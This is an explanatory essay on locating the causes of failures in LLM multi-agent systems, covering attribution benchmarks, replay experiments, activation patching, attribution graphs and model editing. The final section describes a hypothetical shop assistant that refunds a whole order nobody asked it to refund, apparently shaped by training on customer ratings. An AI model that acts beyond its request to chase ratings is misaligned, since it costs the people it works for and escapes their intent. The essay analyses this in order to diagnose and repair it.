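Root-cause analysis traces a failure back to something whose correction would have prevented it. In a system of agents, researchers usually look for one agent and one step. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a team of agents that had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart. One step ran a program that correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu. An agent then misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. An engineer could correct that answer by hand, but the agent to fix is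 the one that misread the result.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) calls the visible mismatch at the end of a run the failure symptom. It may be a wrong answer, a run that stops too early or a requirement that no agent met. Carriers, which are steps that pass on an error they received, often lie between the cause and the symptom. A log may also contain mistakes that a later step corrected, and all of these look wrong to someone reading it.

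Classifying a failure is easier than finding where it began. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) sorted failures into 14 types. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), their work covered more than 1,600 traces and showed that coordination breakdowns and system design flaws did as much harm as the errors of individual models. Such a list helps a company decide what to redesign, but it doesn't locate the cause of a particular failure, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. Cemri and colleagues also found that verification failures were frequent even in successful runs. A skipped check in a failed run may therefore not have caused the failure, just as the address checker ran in every one of the shop's failures without causing them.

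### Two definitions of the decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues, who built the Who&When benchmark, define the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have led to success, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones rerun in response to the correction. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the point of no return, the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. If one agent invents a fact and a later fact-checking agent misses it, they attribute the failure to the checker, because the run could still have succeeded until then.

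Suppose the shop has added a checker, which compares each draft with the carrier's tracking page, and a sender, which sends whatever the checker approves. Another customer asks when her parcel will come:

| Step | Agent | What it did | Would correcting this step have led to success? | Could the run still succeed afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asked for the order and the tracking page | Nothing to correct | Yes |
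| 2 | Order agent | Opened an old order by mistake and reported Thursday | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Search agent | Fetched the tracking page, which gave Monday | Nothing to correct | Yes |
| 4 | Writer | Promised Thursday | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Checker | Approved the draft | Yes | No |
| 6 | Sender | Sent the reply | Nothing to correct | No |

The failure appears at step 6, when the customer receives the wrong date. Step 2 is the earliest step where a correction would have prevented the failure, so the order agent is responsible under the Who&When definition. But the run was still recoverable until the checker approved the draft at step 5.

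The two answers lead to different repairs. Suppose that in 100 runs the checker receives six drafts with a wrong date, four because of the order agent and two because of the writer. It misses half of them, so three customers get a wrong date. A perfect order agent would reduce that number to one. A checker that misses one wrong date in ten would reduce it to 0.6 on average. The shop would do better to improve the checker, but the order agent would still open the wrong order as often as before, and other software may rely on that agent without any check.

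Each definition has a gap when used to assign blame. Under the Who&When definition, a checker that approves everything will almost never be responsible, because the error it should have caught always comes earlier. Under the point-of-no-return definition, an agent can repeatedly make the same mistake and escape responsibility as long as a checker comes after it. An engineer reporting a failure to a manager should name the responsible step under each definition. She should also judge each action by the information available to the agent at that step, as *CoLFA* (2026) does. For example, an order agent that received the wrong order number from the planner is not at fault for using it.

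The point of no return, taken literally, is also hard to establish. A language model that samples its words could in principle write almost anything next, so until the reply is sent, some unlikely continuation could nearly always succeed. People who label runs under this definition have to decide which recoveries were realistic.

### Three ways of having a language model read the log

Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) report in *ASCon* that diagnosing one failure by hand often takes from several minutes to tens of minutes. Zhang, Yin and colleagues therefore tried three ways of giving the job to a language model. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one more step at a time and outputs a yes or no after each on whether the decisive error has occurred, and the search ends at the first yes. In a binary search,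 it chooses which half of the log contains the error, then repeats the choice within that half until one step is left.

The costs differ a lot. For a log of 64 steps with 500 tokens each, they would be roughly:

| Method | Calls to the model | Tokens read in total |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 1 | 32,000 |
| Step by step, stopping at step 10 | 10 | 27,500 |
| Step by step, stopping at step 64 | 64 | 1,040,000 |
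| Binary search | 6 | 63,000 |

The step-by-step figures assume the model rereads the log from the beginning at each call, so a provider that reuses its earlier computation would charge less. The binary search figure assumes the model reads only the part of the log still being searched.

A model that reads the whole log at once can often tell which agent performed badly, but it tends to miss the exact step when the log is long. A model that reads step by step judges each step before seeing its consequences, so it may stop at a mistake that a later agent corrected. In a binary search, the model repeatedly chooses which half of the log contains the error, and one wrong choice rules out the right answer. If it picks the correct half 80% of the time, it will make six correct choices in a row only 26% of the time. The choice is also hard when the error is in the first half of the log and its symptoms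 are in the second.

### Who&When

The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failed runs on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two collections of tasks that require web searches and multi-step reasoning. In 126 of the runs, a program called CaptainAgent had assembled a team of agents for the task. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team in which an orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialists. Experts read each log and marked the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason, based on their judgement of what a correction would have done. They discussed the cases over several rounds until they agreed.

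Liao and colleagues collected these results for methods that did not have the correct answer to the task:

| Method | Agent, hand-designed team | Step, hand-designed team | Agent, assembled teams | Step, assembled teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| All at once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| Step by step | 34.3% | 6.9% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Binary search | 36.2% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 16.6% |

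For the assembled teams, all three methods were worse than a random guess at finding the step. Those logs are short, which makes guessing easier, but the result is still very poor. The all-at-once method did much better at finding the agent, but agent accuracy is a coarser measure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the same agent may act many times in a run, so a method can name the right agent but the wrong step. If the agent is an orchestrator that took 30 of a run's 80 steps, the engineer still has 30 steps to check.

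### Full traces and partial traces

The logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues judged that for at least 21% of the 184 failures, a developer could not reliably find the cause from such a log. In the six-step run, for instance, a log of outputs shows that the order agent reported Thursday, but not whether the planner had passed on the wrong order number.

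They therefore built a benchmark called TraceElephant, with 220 failed runs from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. For every step it records the full input as well as the output and the tool calls. For every run it also includes the prompts, the list of agents and the code, so that a researcher can run the system again. To see how much each kind of information matters, the researchers let a model look through the traces with some fields removed:

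| What the model could read | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues describe the rise from 17% to 30% as a 76% improvement, which is correct in relative terms. The comparison is fair because the runs and labels are the same throughout. It is good evidence for recording inputs, which OpenTelemetry leaves out by default. Even with all the information visible, the model picked the wrong step in 70% of cases. It was also given the correct answer to the task or the results of the software tests, and without them its accuracy in identifying the step fell from 30.3% to 26.1%.

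In one system, Magentic-One, the model was much better at finding late errors than early ones. It found 52% of the decisive steps that fell in the last third of the log but only 8% of those in the first third. Most of Magentic-One's decisive errors came early, and a bad plan at the start may look reasonable until the searches based on it fail.

TraceElephant also reversed one of the earlier results. The all-at-once method found the correct step in 28.1% of runs, compared with 16.7% for the step-by-step method and 12.9% for binary search. Chen and colleagues suspect that the larger number of steps is the reason. CaptainAgent's runs average 20.5 language-model calls in TraceElephant and 9.6 in Who&When, so the later calls of a step-by-step reading may have contained too much text for the model to handle.

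### Results since August 2026

Newer methods do much better than the three simple ones, but their makers tested them on different collections:

| Method | Test set | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-propagation modelling | Who&When, 58 runs of the hand-designed team | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Error-propagation modelling | Who&When, 126 runs of assembled teams | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| ASCon | TracerTraj, 790 runs | 81.0% | 63.3% |
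| ASCon, no further training | Who&When, all 184 runs | 45.7% | 20.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with ASCon's predictions | Who&When, all 184 runs | 67.4% | 43.5% |

Liao and colleagues use error-propagation modelling. A language model first finds the step where the symptom appears and maps which steps used information from which others. It follows this map backwards from the symptom, then forwards, noting where each error enters, spreads, changes or gets corrected. It also looks for loops, in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. Together, these searches leave at most four candidates, and for each one the model judges whether a small repair would have prevented the failure. Step accuracy on the assembled teams fell from 50% to 33% without the search for loops, and to 13% without the search along the map.

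Liao and colleagues claim the best step accuracy on Who&When. For the hand-designed team, they report a lead of 3.45 percentage points over the previous best, which amounts to 19 correct answers in 58 runs instead of 17. The lead also depends on the language model. Their method did best with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. With three newer open-weight models, its accuracy on the assembled teams was only about 40%, below the 45.6% they list for an earlier method.

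Jiang and colleagues trained ASCon, a small network, on 3,208 labelled runs. It represents each step as a vector and mixes in information from the steps before and after it, using a separate calculation for each direction. Earlier steps help show whether an action was wrong, and later steps show what it led to. The network then combines each agent's steps into a vector for that agent, adds this vector to the agent's steps, and gives every agent and step a probability of being at fault.

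The drop from 63.3% to 20.1% shows how much a change of dataset matters. ASCon trained on TracerTraj, which comes from *AgenTracer*. *AgenTracer* produced labelled failures by replaying runs with corrections and by deliberately inserting faults. A network can learn what inserted faults look like and still miss the natural ones in Who&When. ASCon was more useful when another model used its predictions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found the correct step in 22.3% of the Who&When runs on its own, and in 43.5% with ASCon's predictions. Error-propagation modelling did about as well, with two results that combine to 44.6% over all 184 runs.

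Guo and colleagues examine handoffs, the points where one agent uses information from another. Their program estimates which earlier steps each decision relied on, then checks whether the receiving agent used that information faithfully, misread it, passed on an existing error or repaired one. On 1,228 failed runs from five collections, it found the correct step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than the all-at-once method. Mapping the dependencies alone helped in only some collections, but adding the handoff checks improved accuracy in all four collections where they tested this. In the birthplace example, the dependency map would show that the agent had used the program's result, but an engineer would need the handoff check to learn that the agent had misread it.

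A newer language model doesn't solve the problem by itself. *ReCast* (2026) ran the step-by-step method with three recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on parts of Who&When and TraceElephant, and accuracy ranged from 11% to 32%.

Published figures cover different sets of runs, which matters when comparing them. *CatchBench* (2026) uses only the 126 runs of assembled teams and excludes the 58 longer ones, while *DeFA* (2026) pools all 184. Many researchers now also use *Who&When Pro*, which has 12,326 failed runs. It replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then injects a failure, so where the fault entered is known for certain, but the faults are artificial.

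### Correcting a step and running the system again

None of the scores above measures causes directly, because most of the labels and nearly all of the predictions come from reading logs. To test whether a step caused a failure, an engineer can restore the system to its state just before that step, replace the step's output with a corrected one, and let the system run to the end. She repeats this many times, does the same with the original output, and compares the success rates. This method requires a clear test of success, so it doesn't work for actions that were merely surprising.

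One rerun proves little because the agents' choices vary from run to run. Suppose an engineer corrects a step, reruns the system once, and it succeeds. If the system succeeds in 40% of reruns whatever she changes, a useless correction would give her that result 40% of the time. If she also runs the uncorrected version once, it will fail while the uselessly corrected one succeeds in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of such attempts. With five reruns of each version, she might see four successes with the correction and two without. If the six successes had fallen at random among the ten runs, a gap at least that large in favour of the correction would still turn up 26% of the time. With 20 reruns of each and the same success rates, 16 successes against 8, the chance is about 1%.

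Replay can also bring the two definitions of the decisive error together. In the six-step run, the engineer could keep the recorded steps up to a certain point and run the rest 20 times:

| Recorded steps kept | Successes in 20 reruns |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19 |
| 1–2 | 12 |
| 1–3 | 12 |
| 1–4 | 10 |
| 1–5 | 0 |

When only the planner's step is kept, the order agent gets a fresh try and usually opens the right order. When the order agent's mistake is kept too, the run succeeds only if the writer or the checker notices the conflict with the tracking page. The order agent's mistake lowered the chance of success from about 95% to 60%, and the checker's approval lowered it from 50% to zero. A manager can learn more from these two drops than from an argument about which step was decisive. Twenty failures do not prove that failure was inevitable, since a system that succeeds 10% of the time would fail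 20 times in a row in 12% of such tests.

The correction can also help even if the suspected step did not cause the failure. A message such as "check the date in the current order" might improve the agents' work wherever it appears, by making them more careful. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's REFLECT method guards against this by also inserting a harmless message and by making the correction at the wrong step. If these work as well as the real correction, the engineer has learned nothing about the step she suspected.

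Restoring the earlier state exactly is also difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a test system at 24 points, restored copies from each, and continued the run with a fixed program instead of a language model. Simulated tools failed at random, 5% of the time in one test and 20% in another. The hashes of the saved files matched the original state, and copies restored from the same point always agreed with one another. Yet the copies departed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points in the 5% test and at 20 in the 20% test, which comparing them only with each other would not have revealed. The snapshots had left out the position in the random number sequence, and saving it removed every difference. The final result of the task never changed in these tests, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp do not know whether such differences would affect a language model's behaviour. They ask researchers to report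 how often a restored run matches the original, and say that no such figure is reported for any of the replay methods they examined.

Real systems are harder to replay exactly than a test program. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) replayed 111 recorded runs of software repair and matched 80 exactly. The study dropped the other 31 because continuing from a different state would measure a different history. The dropped runs printed values that change every time, so the results may not apply to failures that involve such values.

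Chen and colleagues used a form of replay that needs less computation. Their program proposed up to three suspect steps, changed the input of each to steer the agent away from the suspected error, and checked the next three steps for improvement. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more of the 220 runs. They stopped after three steps because many of the failures came from the design of the system, so a corrected run might still fail later. But their benchmark defines the correct answer as the step where a run passes its point of no return, and three steps are too few to show that.

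### Disagreement and several causes

The three annotators of TraceElephant each had at least a year of experience building and debugging multi-agent systems. Chen and colleagues measured agreement between the annotators' first, independent labels on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. The annotators then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed on every label. Some of the final labels may therefore be ones the annotators first disagreed on, and a program that gives the rejected answer in such a case is counted as wrong.

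Annotators agree more on some questions than on others. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports agreement of 0.929, on a similar scale, among people who sorted failures on a software benchmark into categories. Running code may also help with such questions. The best automatic system in that study, which could execute the code and run the tests, reached an agreement of 0.833. Most annotators of agent failures cannot check their answers this way. The annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) judged from the log alone whether a correction would have saved the run.

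Some disagreement would remain even with perfect annotators, because a failure may have several causes. In the six-step run, the mistakes of the order agent and the checker were both necessary, so correcting either would have saved the reply. The definitions then do no more than choose between them. The opposite case is harder to detect. Suppose the search agent had also misread the tracking page as Thursday, so that the writer had two sources for the same wrong date. Replays might give these results:

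| Correction | Successes in 20 reruns |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Order agent's date | 2 |
| Search agent's date | 1 |
| Both dates | 18 |

An engineer who tried one correction at a time would conclude that neither date mattered. The two mistakes are redundant causes, and under the Who&When definition neither is a decisive error. To find them, she has to correct steps in pairs. A run of 20 steps has 190 pairs, and testing them all at 20 reruns per pair would take 3,800 reruns, so she first needs to use the log to narrow down which pairs to test. Two steps that supplied the same wrong fact are an obvious pair to try.

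Benchmarks are beginning to accept more than one answer about which agent or step caused a failure. *RecordRoute* (2026) accepts any agent or step from a set of correct answers, and some runs in *Who&When Pro* also have more than one acceptable answer. This helps when several answers are each reasonable, but a method can still score full marks by naming only one of two causes that a company would have to fix together.

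The cause may also lie outside the steps of the run. *CARE* (2026), which deals with customer-service agents, replays failures while changing the model, the instructions and the tools separately. If the order agent opens old orders because its instructions don't mention order dates, correcting step 2 will fix this reply, but the next customer will still get a wrong date. When the replays cannot isolate one cause, *CARE* labels the failure "multi-cause or unknown", so that nobody retrains a model to compensate for a broken tool.

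## Finding the cause inside a network

Sometimes a replay can trace a failure only as far as one agent. If the shop's writer received the right date and still promised the wrong one, the log has no more steps to examine, because the writer is a single language model. The engineer then has to look inside the network. Before studying its attention heads, she should rule out a bug in the software that runs it, which is easier to check.

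### Ordinary software faults

Jahan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Why Attention Fails*, collected 555 faults that developers had reported between 2021 and 2024 in networks that use attention. Of these, 292 arose in the attention machinery itself:

| Where the fault lay | Share of the 292 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Masks, which hide some tokens from others | 25.0% | Tokens attend to padding |
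| Queries, keys, values and the division into heads | 21.9% | Tables have sizes that don't fit together |
| The kernel that computes attention | 18.5% | The server switches to a slower kernel without a warning |
| Attention scores | 13.0% | The code omits the division by √d |
| Token positions | 11.6% | A token gets an outdated position |
| The cache of earlier keys and values | 7.9% | One processor uses stale values |
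| The variant of attention chosen at run time | 2.1% | A default setting turns off part of the mechanism |

About 64% of these faults caused a crash or another visible error. Another 22% silently produced wrong outputs, and 14% appeared only after long use or in rare conditions. In one version of BERT, for example, switching on the cache produced wrong positions and attention weights without an error message. The real share of silent faults is probably higher, since the collection includes only faults that somebody noticed. Some of them would be easy to mistake for bad reasoning. If a server processes several conversations together with a faulty mask, text from one can affect another, and the shop's customer might receive her neighbour's delivery date.

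Jahan and colleagues also derived four diagnostic rules. One points to a masking fault if, for example, a row of attention weights doesn't add up to 1. When a rule's pattern appeared, it indicated the right category of fault in 87–93% of cases. They report that the rules explain 33.0% of the attention-specific faults, but the counts in their table add up to 87 of 292, or 29.8%. The rules would probably do worse on new faults, because the researchers tested them on the same faults they were derived from.

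The paper is also an example of how easily people settle on a root cause. It says Google paused Gemini's image generation in 2024 because of miscalculated attention weights. Google itself said it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had not allowed for prompts where a range was wrong.

To check for a bug of this kind, the engineer can run the stored text through a plain, slow version of the same network. If the slow version gives the right date by a margin too large for rounding to explain the difference, she should suspect the server's software.

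### Activation patching

If both versions promise Thursday, she can try activation patching, the method with which Basu and colleagues found the heads that copy an answer from a document. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure, which takes three runs. To find out how a date gets from the memory record into the reply, the engineer could do the following:

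1. In the clean run, she gives the writer a record that says Thursday and stores the output of every head.
2. In the corrupted run, she changes the record to Monday.
3. In the patched run, she uses the Monday text again but replaces one head's output with the stored value from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

She also needs a score for each run. Before the final softmax, a network gives every possible next token a number called a logit. She subtracts the logit for "Monday" from the logit for "Thursday". Suppose the result is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. Because softmax uses exponentials, "Thursday" is about 20 times as likely as "Monday" in the clean run. In the corrupted run "Monday" is 2.7 times as likely as "Thursday", and in the patched run it is the other way round. The recovered share is

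(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.5

Restoring this head's output brings back half of the difference between the two runs, but the head doesn't necessarily contain half of the answer. The shares restored by different heads need not add up to 1, because restoring one head also changes what later parts of the network compute. A head that pushes the output toward the wrong answer can have a negative share.

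### What the choice of corruption changes

Patching can only find parts that respond to the difference between the two texts. If the engineer changes the day in the record, she will find heads that carry information about the day. If she changes the order number so that a different record applies, she will find heads that help select the record.

Zhang and Nanda saw this effect with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified three heads in GPT-2 Small that copy the name into the answer. Zhang and Nanda missed most of these heads when they changed the second "John", but found all three with almost every variant of the method when they changed the two names at the start of the sentence.

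Some researchers corrupt a word by adding random noise to its vector. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with swapping in a similar word. On factual questions, GPT-2 XL's middle layers looked two to five times as important at their peak with noise as with swapping. They suspect that noise puts the network in a state that never occurred in training. In ordinary sentences, 0.58 of the name-copying heads' attention went to the right name. With noise, 0.26 went to the right name and 0.21 to the wrong one, so the noise had disturbed the heads as well as removing information. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words where possible, though they tested only models of up to 6 billion parameters.

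The two texts must also have the same number of tokens so that their positions match. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) could therefore apply patching to replaced and misspelled words but not to missing or inserted ones. For the same reason, the engineer has to replace the memory record with text that has the same number of tokens instead of deleting it.

The choice of metric also affects which heads a search finds. Zhang and Nanda found that the right name had an average probability of only 0.03 after one kind of corruption. Unlike the logit difference, which has no lower limit, a probability cannot fall below zero. A head that made the right name less likely could therefore lower its probability by at most 0.03, and a search based on probabilities missed one such head.

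### Redundant causes and self-repair

Two heads can supply the same information, just as two agents can supply the same wrong date. Suppose heads A and B both copy the day from the record, and either is enough:

| Heads left in place | "Thursday" logit minus "Monday" logit |
|---|---|
| A and B | 3 |
| B only | 3 |
| A only | 3 |
| Neither | −1 |

Removing one head at a time therefore shows no effect, while restoring one head at a time in the corrupted run gives each a recovered share of 1. If restoring a head gives full recovery but removing it causes no loss, another head probably does the same job. Testing every pair is rarely practical, because 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs. As Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution*, a complete causal account would need a run for every possible combination of parts, which is 2ⁿ runs for n parts.

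In this example, both heads are active all the time. Sometimes the second head becomes important only after the first is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes experiments on factual recall in which removing one attention layer increased the effect of another. Earlier researchers had found similar "backup heads" in GPT-2 Small. This compensation is surprising because nobody removes layers during normal use, and the spare capacity looks like a waste of parameters.

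*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the compensation by comparing the head's direct effect with how far the answer's logit falls when the researcher removes the head. The direct effect is what the head's output adds to that logit without passing through later parts of the network. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the logit falls by 0.2, later parts have made up for 0.3, and an ordinary ablation would understate the head's direct contribution by more than half. If the logit fell by 0.7 instead, the removal would have made later parts work worse, and the ablation would exaggerate the head's direct contribution. An engineer can separate the direct effect from the later parts' response by holding those parts at their recorded values while she removes the head.

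### Locating a fact and editing it

Engineers who have located a cause usually want to repair it, and many researchers have treated a successful repair as confirmation that they had found the right place. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had learned.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" tested whether finding where a model stores a fact shows where to edit it. The researchers located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching that adds noise to the subject of a sentence and then restores the feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring layers. They also edited the weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a chosen false answer. The tracing results did little to predict whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, the editing method's default,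 the correlation between tracing and success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Across four editing methods and several versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2%.

Part of the reason is that the main editing method averaged above 96% success at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. The results were similar for other measures, though, such as whether an edit carried over to rephrased sentences. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from many others. In their view, tracing does show where the network carries the information during a run, but this is a different question from where a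 change would alter the answer.

Wang and Veitch (2025) give a still clearer case in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* Earlier researchers had made a model's answers more truthful by shifting the outputs of 16 of its 1,024 heads. Shifts calculated by the original method worked much better on those 16 heads than on random ones. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random sets often did just as well as the chosen one. They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and 5 of these edits worked as well as training the whole model. So if the engineer adjusts a head and the writer starts giving the right date, she has found a place from which she can control the reply, but not necessarily the cause of the error. She should put the same effort into editing some randomly chosen heads and compare the results.

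*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) reports more hopeful results. It confirms that choosing which parts to edit by their effect on the output often works no better than editing the whole model. But the researchers also looked for the layers where a model retrieves a fact, before later layers turn it into an answer. For a set of athletes, they trained simple classifiers to read each athlete's sport from the model's internal values, and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly. Edits to those layers held up better when the researchers asked multiple-choice questions, or retrained the model on half of the original facts to see whether the rest came back. Locating parts can therefore help with editing if the researcher knows which step of the computation they perform.

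Such questions are hard to settle because nobody has an independent record of which weights hold a fact. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that checking one locating method against another shows only whether they agree, so it decides where a model will store certain data before training the model on them. The success of an edit also seems to depend on how the model is organised. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tested three methods of removing knowledge and found that they did less damage to other knowledge in models whose internal representations overlapped less. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the best places to edit were units that were rarely active and had a clear on and off state. Units whose output corresponded to a recognisable word were, if anything, slightly worse places to edit, so a readable label is a poor reason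 to choose a unit.

### Attribution graphs

Patching gives a number for each part but doesn't show how the parts work together. For that, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). A graph covers one prompt, and its links show which internal features activated which others on the way to the answer. The researchers build it in four steps:

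1. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward parts using a large dictionary of features. Each feature reads from one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones.
2. They run the model on the prompt and record the active features. Error terms make up for whatever the transcoder gets wrong, so that the total still matches the model's real output.
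3. They fix the attention weights and the normalisation factors at their values from that run. One feature's direct effect on another is then its activity multiplied by a constant.
4. They remove the weak links, group and label the remaining features, and test the resulting account by changing those features in the original model.

The researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from "Dallas" through features for Texas to features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered Sacramento.

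The third step simplifies the arithmetic by treating attention as fixed. A feature's effect on attention passes through a softmax, so it is not proportional to the feature's activity. As a result, the graph cannot explain the attention itself. In the shop's case, it could show that a head carried "Thursday" from the memory record to the end of the text, but not why the head attended to the record rather than the note about the previous order.

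Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues addressed this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). Since a head's score is the product of a query and a key, writing each of them as a sum of features turns the score into a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. With invented numbers, the scores for the two copies of "Thursday" might break down like this:

| Feature at the end of the text | Feature at the copy | Copy in the record | Copy in the note |
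|---|---|---|---|
| A weekday comes next | Weekday | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A weekday comes next | Which order it belongs to | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Question about the current order | Weekday | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Question about the current order | Which order it belongs to | 1.2 | −0.9 |
| Total | | 3.0 | 0.8 |

The head attends to both copies because they are weekdays. The record's copy scores higher because it belongs to the current order, and after the softmax it gets about nine times the weight of the other. This breakdown explains the scores, but the final weights also depend on the scores at every other position in the text.

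Attribution graphs often fail to explain an output. When the largest transcoder in *Circuit Tracing* replaced the feed-forward parts without error terms, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original in only about half of cases. In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the researchers estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They were judging their own work, and the published examples come mostly from the successes. An investigator can't choose which prompt produced the disputed output, so she may not get a readable graph for it.

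### Learning which parts matter

In September 2026, Arora and colleagues published a method that learns a ranking of parts from many combinations, without testing each part separately. Every part starts with a score of zero. At each training step, the program draws a random number k and runs the clean text. It leaves roughly the k highest-scoring parts alone and replaces the other parts' values with those from the corrupted run. It then adjusts the scores to keep the output close to the clean answer.

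The replacement is gradual, which lets the program calculate how to improve the scores. A part with score s keeps a share σ(s + c) of its own value and takes the rest from the corrupted run. The function σ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, and the program picks c so that the shares add up to k. For three heads with scores of 2, 0 and −2, the shares are:

| k | c | First head | Second head | Third head |
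|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.11 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

Every share rises with k, so the larger sets contain the smaller ones, and a single ranking works for sets of every size. The method is named after Russian dolls, which nest in the same way.

On the leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, the method averaged 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark measures how much of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs remains when only the chosen parts keep their clean values, averaged over sets of different sizes. A method that matched the full network at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the output favoured the right answer far more strongly with only the chosen parts kept clean than it did with the whole network, presumably because the method left out parts that reduced support for that answer.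 Leaving those parts out helps to find what supports an answer, but an account of what the network did has to include them.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the score has no upper limit and depends mostly on large sets. They propose another measure that rewards small sets that still favor the right answer. On that measure, their method was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the kind of part.

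The method has other limits. If either of two heads is enough to produce the behavior, the ranking may put one of them far down the list, because a small set needs only the other. The scores describe a collection of examples rather than one output, so an engineer would first have to write many pairs of conversations like the disputed one. The tests covered only models with up to 8 billion parameters.

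The method can also compare two versions of a model. In one case study, returning 1–2% of the weights to their earlier values removed a behaviour that later training had added. This would help a company whose assistant changed after an update. But given Wang and Veitch's results, a different set of weights might have worked as well.

### The access each method needs

| Method | What the investigator needs |
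|---|---|
| Checks for software faults | The code, and internal values from a running copy |
| Activation patching | The weights, and software that can read and overwrite internal values |
| Editing | The weights, and permission to change them |
| Attribution graphs | The weights, and a transcoder trained for that model |
| Matryoshka attribution | The weights, gradients and many matched pairs of texts |

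A company that runs an open-weight model can use all of these methods, though training a transcoder takes a lot of computation. A shop that rents its model through an API can only send text and read the output, which on some APIs includes the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. The difference between two log probabilities equals the difference between the two tokens' logits, because the softmax divides both exponentials by the same total. If "Thursday" and "Monday" are both among the tokens returned, the shop can measure the logit difference of 3 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run, and so show that the date in the record affects the reply.

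Because the shop can't do the patched run, it can't find out which head carried the date, whether another head would have replaced it, or whether a faulty mask on the provider's server let in text from another conversation. It could repeat the experiment on an open-weight model, but the results might not apply to the model it rents. To learn more, it would have to ask the provider to do the patched run on the version that answered the customer.

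## Finding out why a system chose an action

Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant only where her late parcel is, and the assistant refunds the whole order. She is pleased, and every step of the run finished without an error, but the shop has lost a sale. The manager wants to know why the assistant issued the refund. Methods for locating a decisive error don't help, because the run succeeded by the usual measures.

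*The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a nearly identical case, in which the assistant's memory contained a record of an earlier refund that had earned a high score.

### Three meanings of "why"

The manager could get three different answers:

| What she might be asking | Possible answer | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| What in the context moved the system? | A memory record about a refund with a top rating | Delete the record |
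| What goal did the system state or represent? | Its reasoning text mentions keeping the customer satisfied | Instruct it to refund only on request |
| What had training rewarded? | Replies that customers rated highly | Change the reward and retrain |

All three explanations can be true of the same refund. Training on ratings could have made the model sensitive to anything connected with them, the memory record then supplied a note about ratings, and the reasoning text described the result as concern for the customer. If the engineer deletes the record, she prevents this refund, but another note about ratings may trigger the next one. The explanation about training applies equally to every conversation, so it can't explain why this customer got a refund and the one before her didn't.

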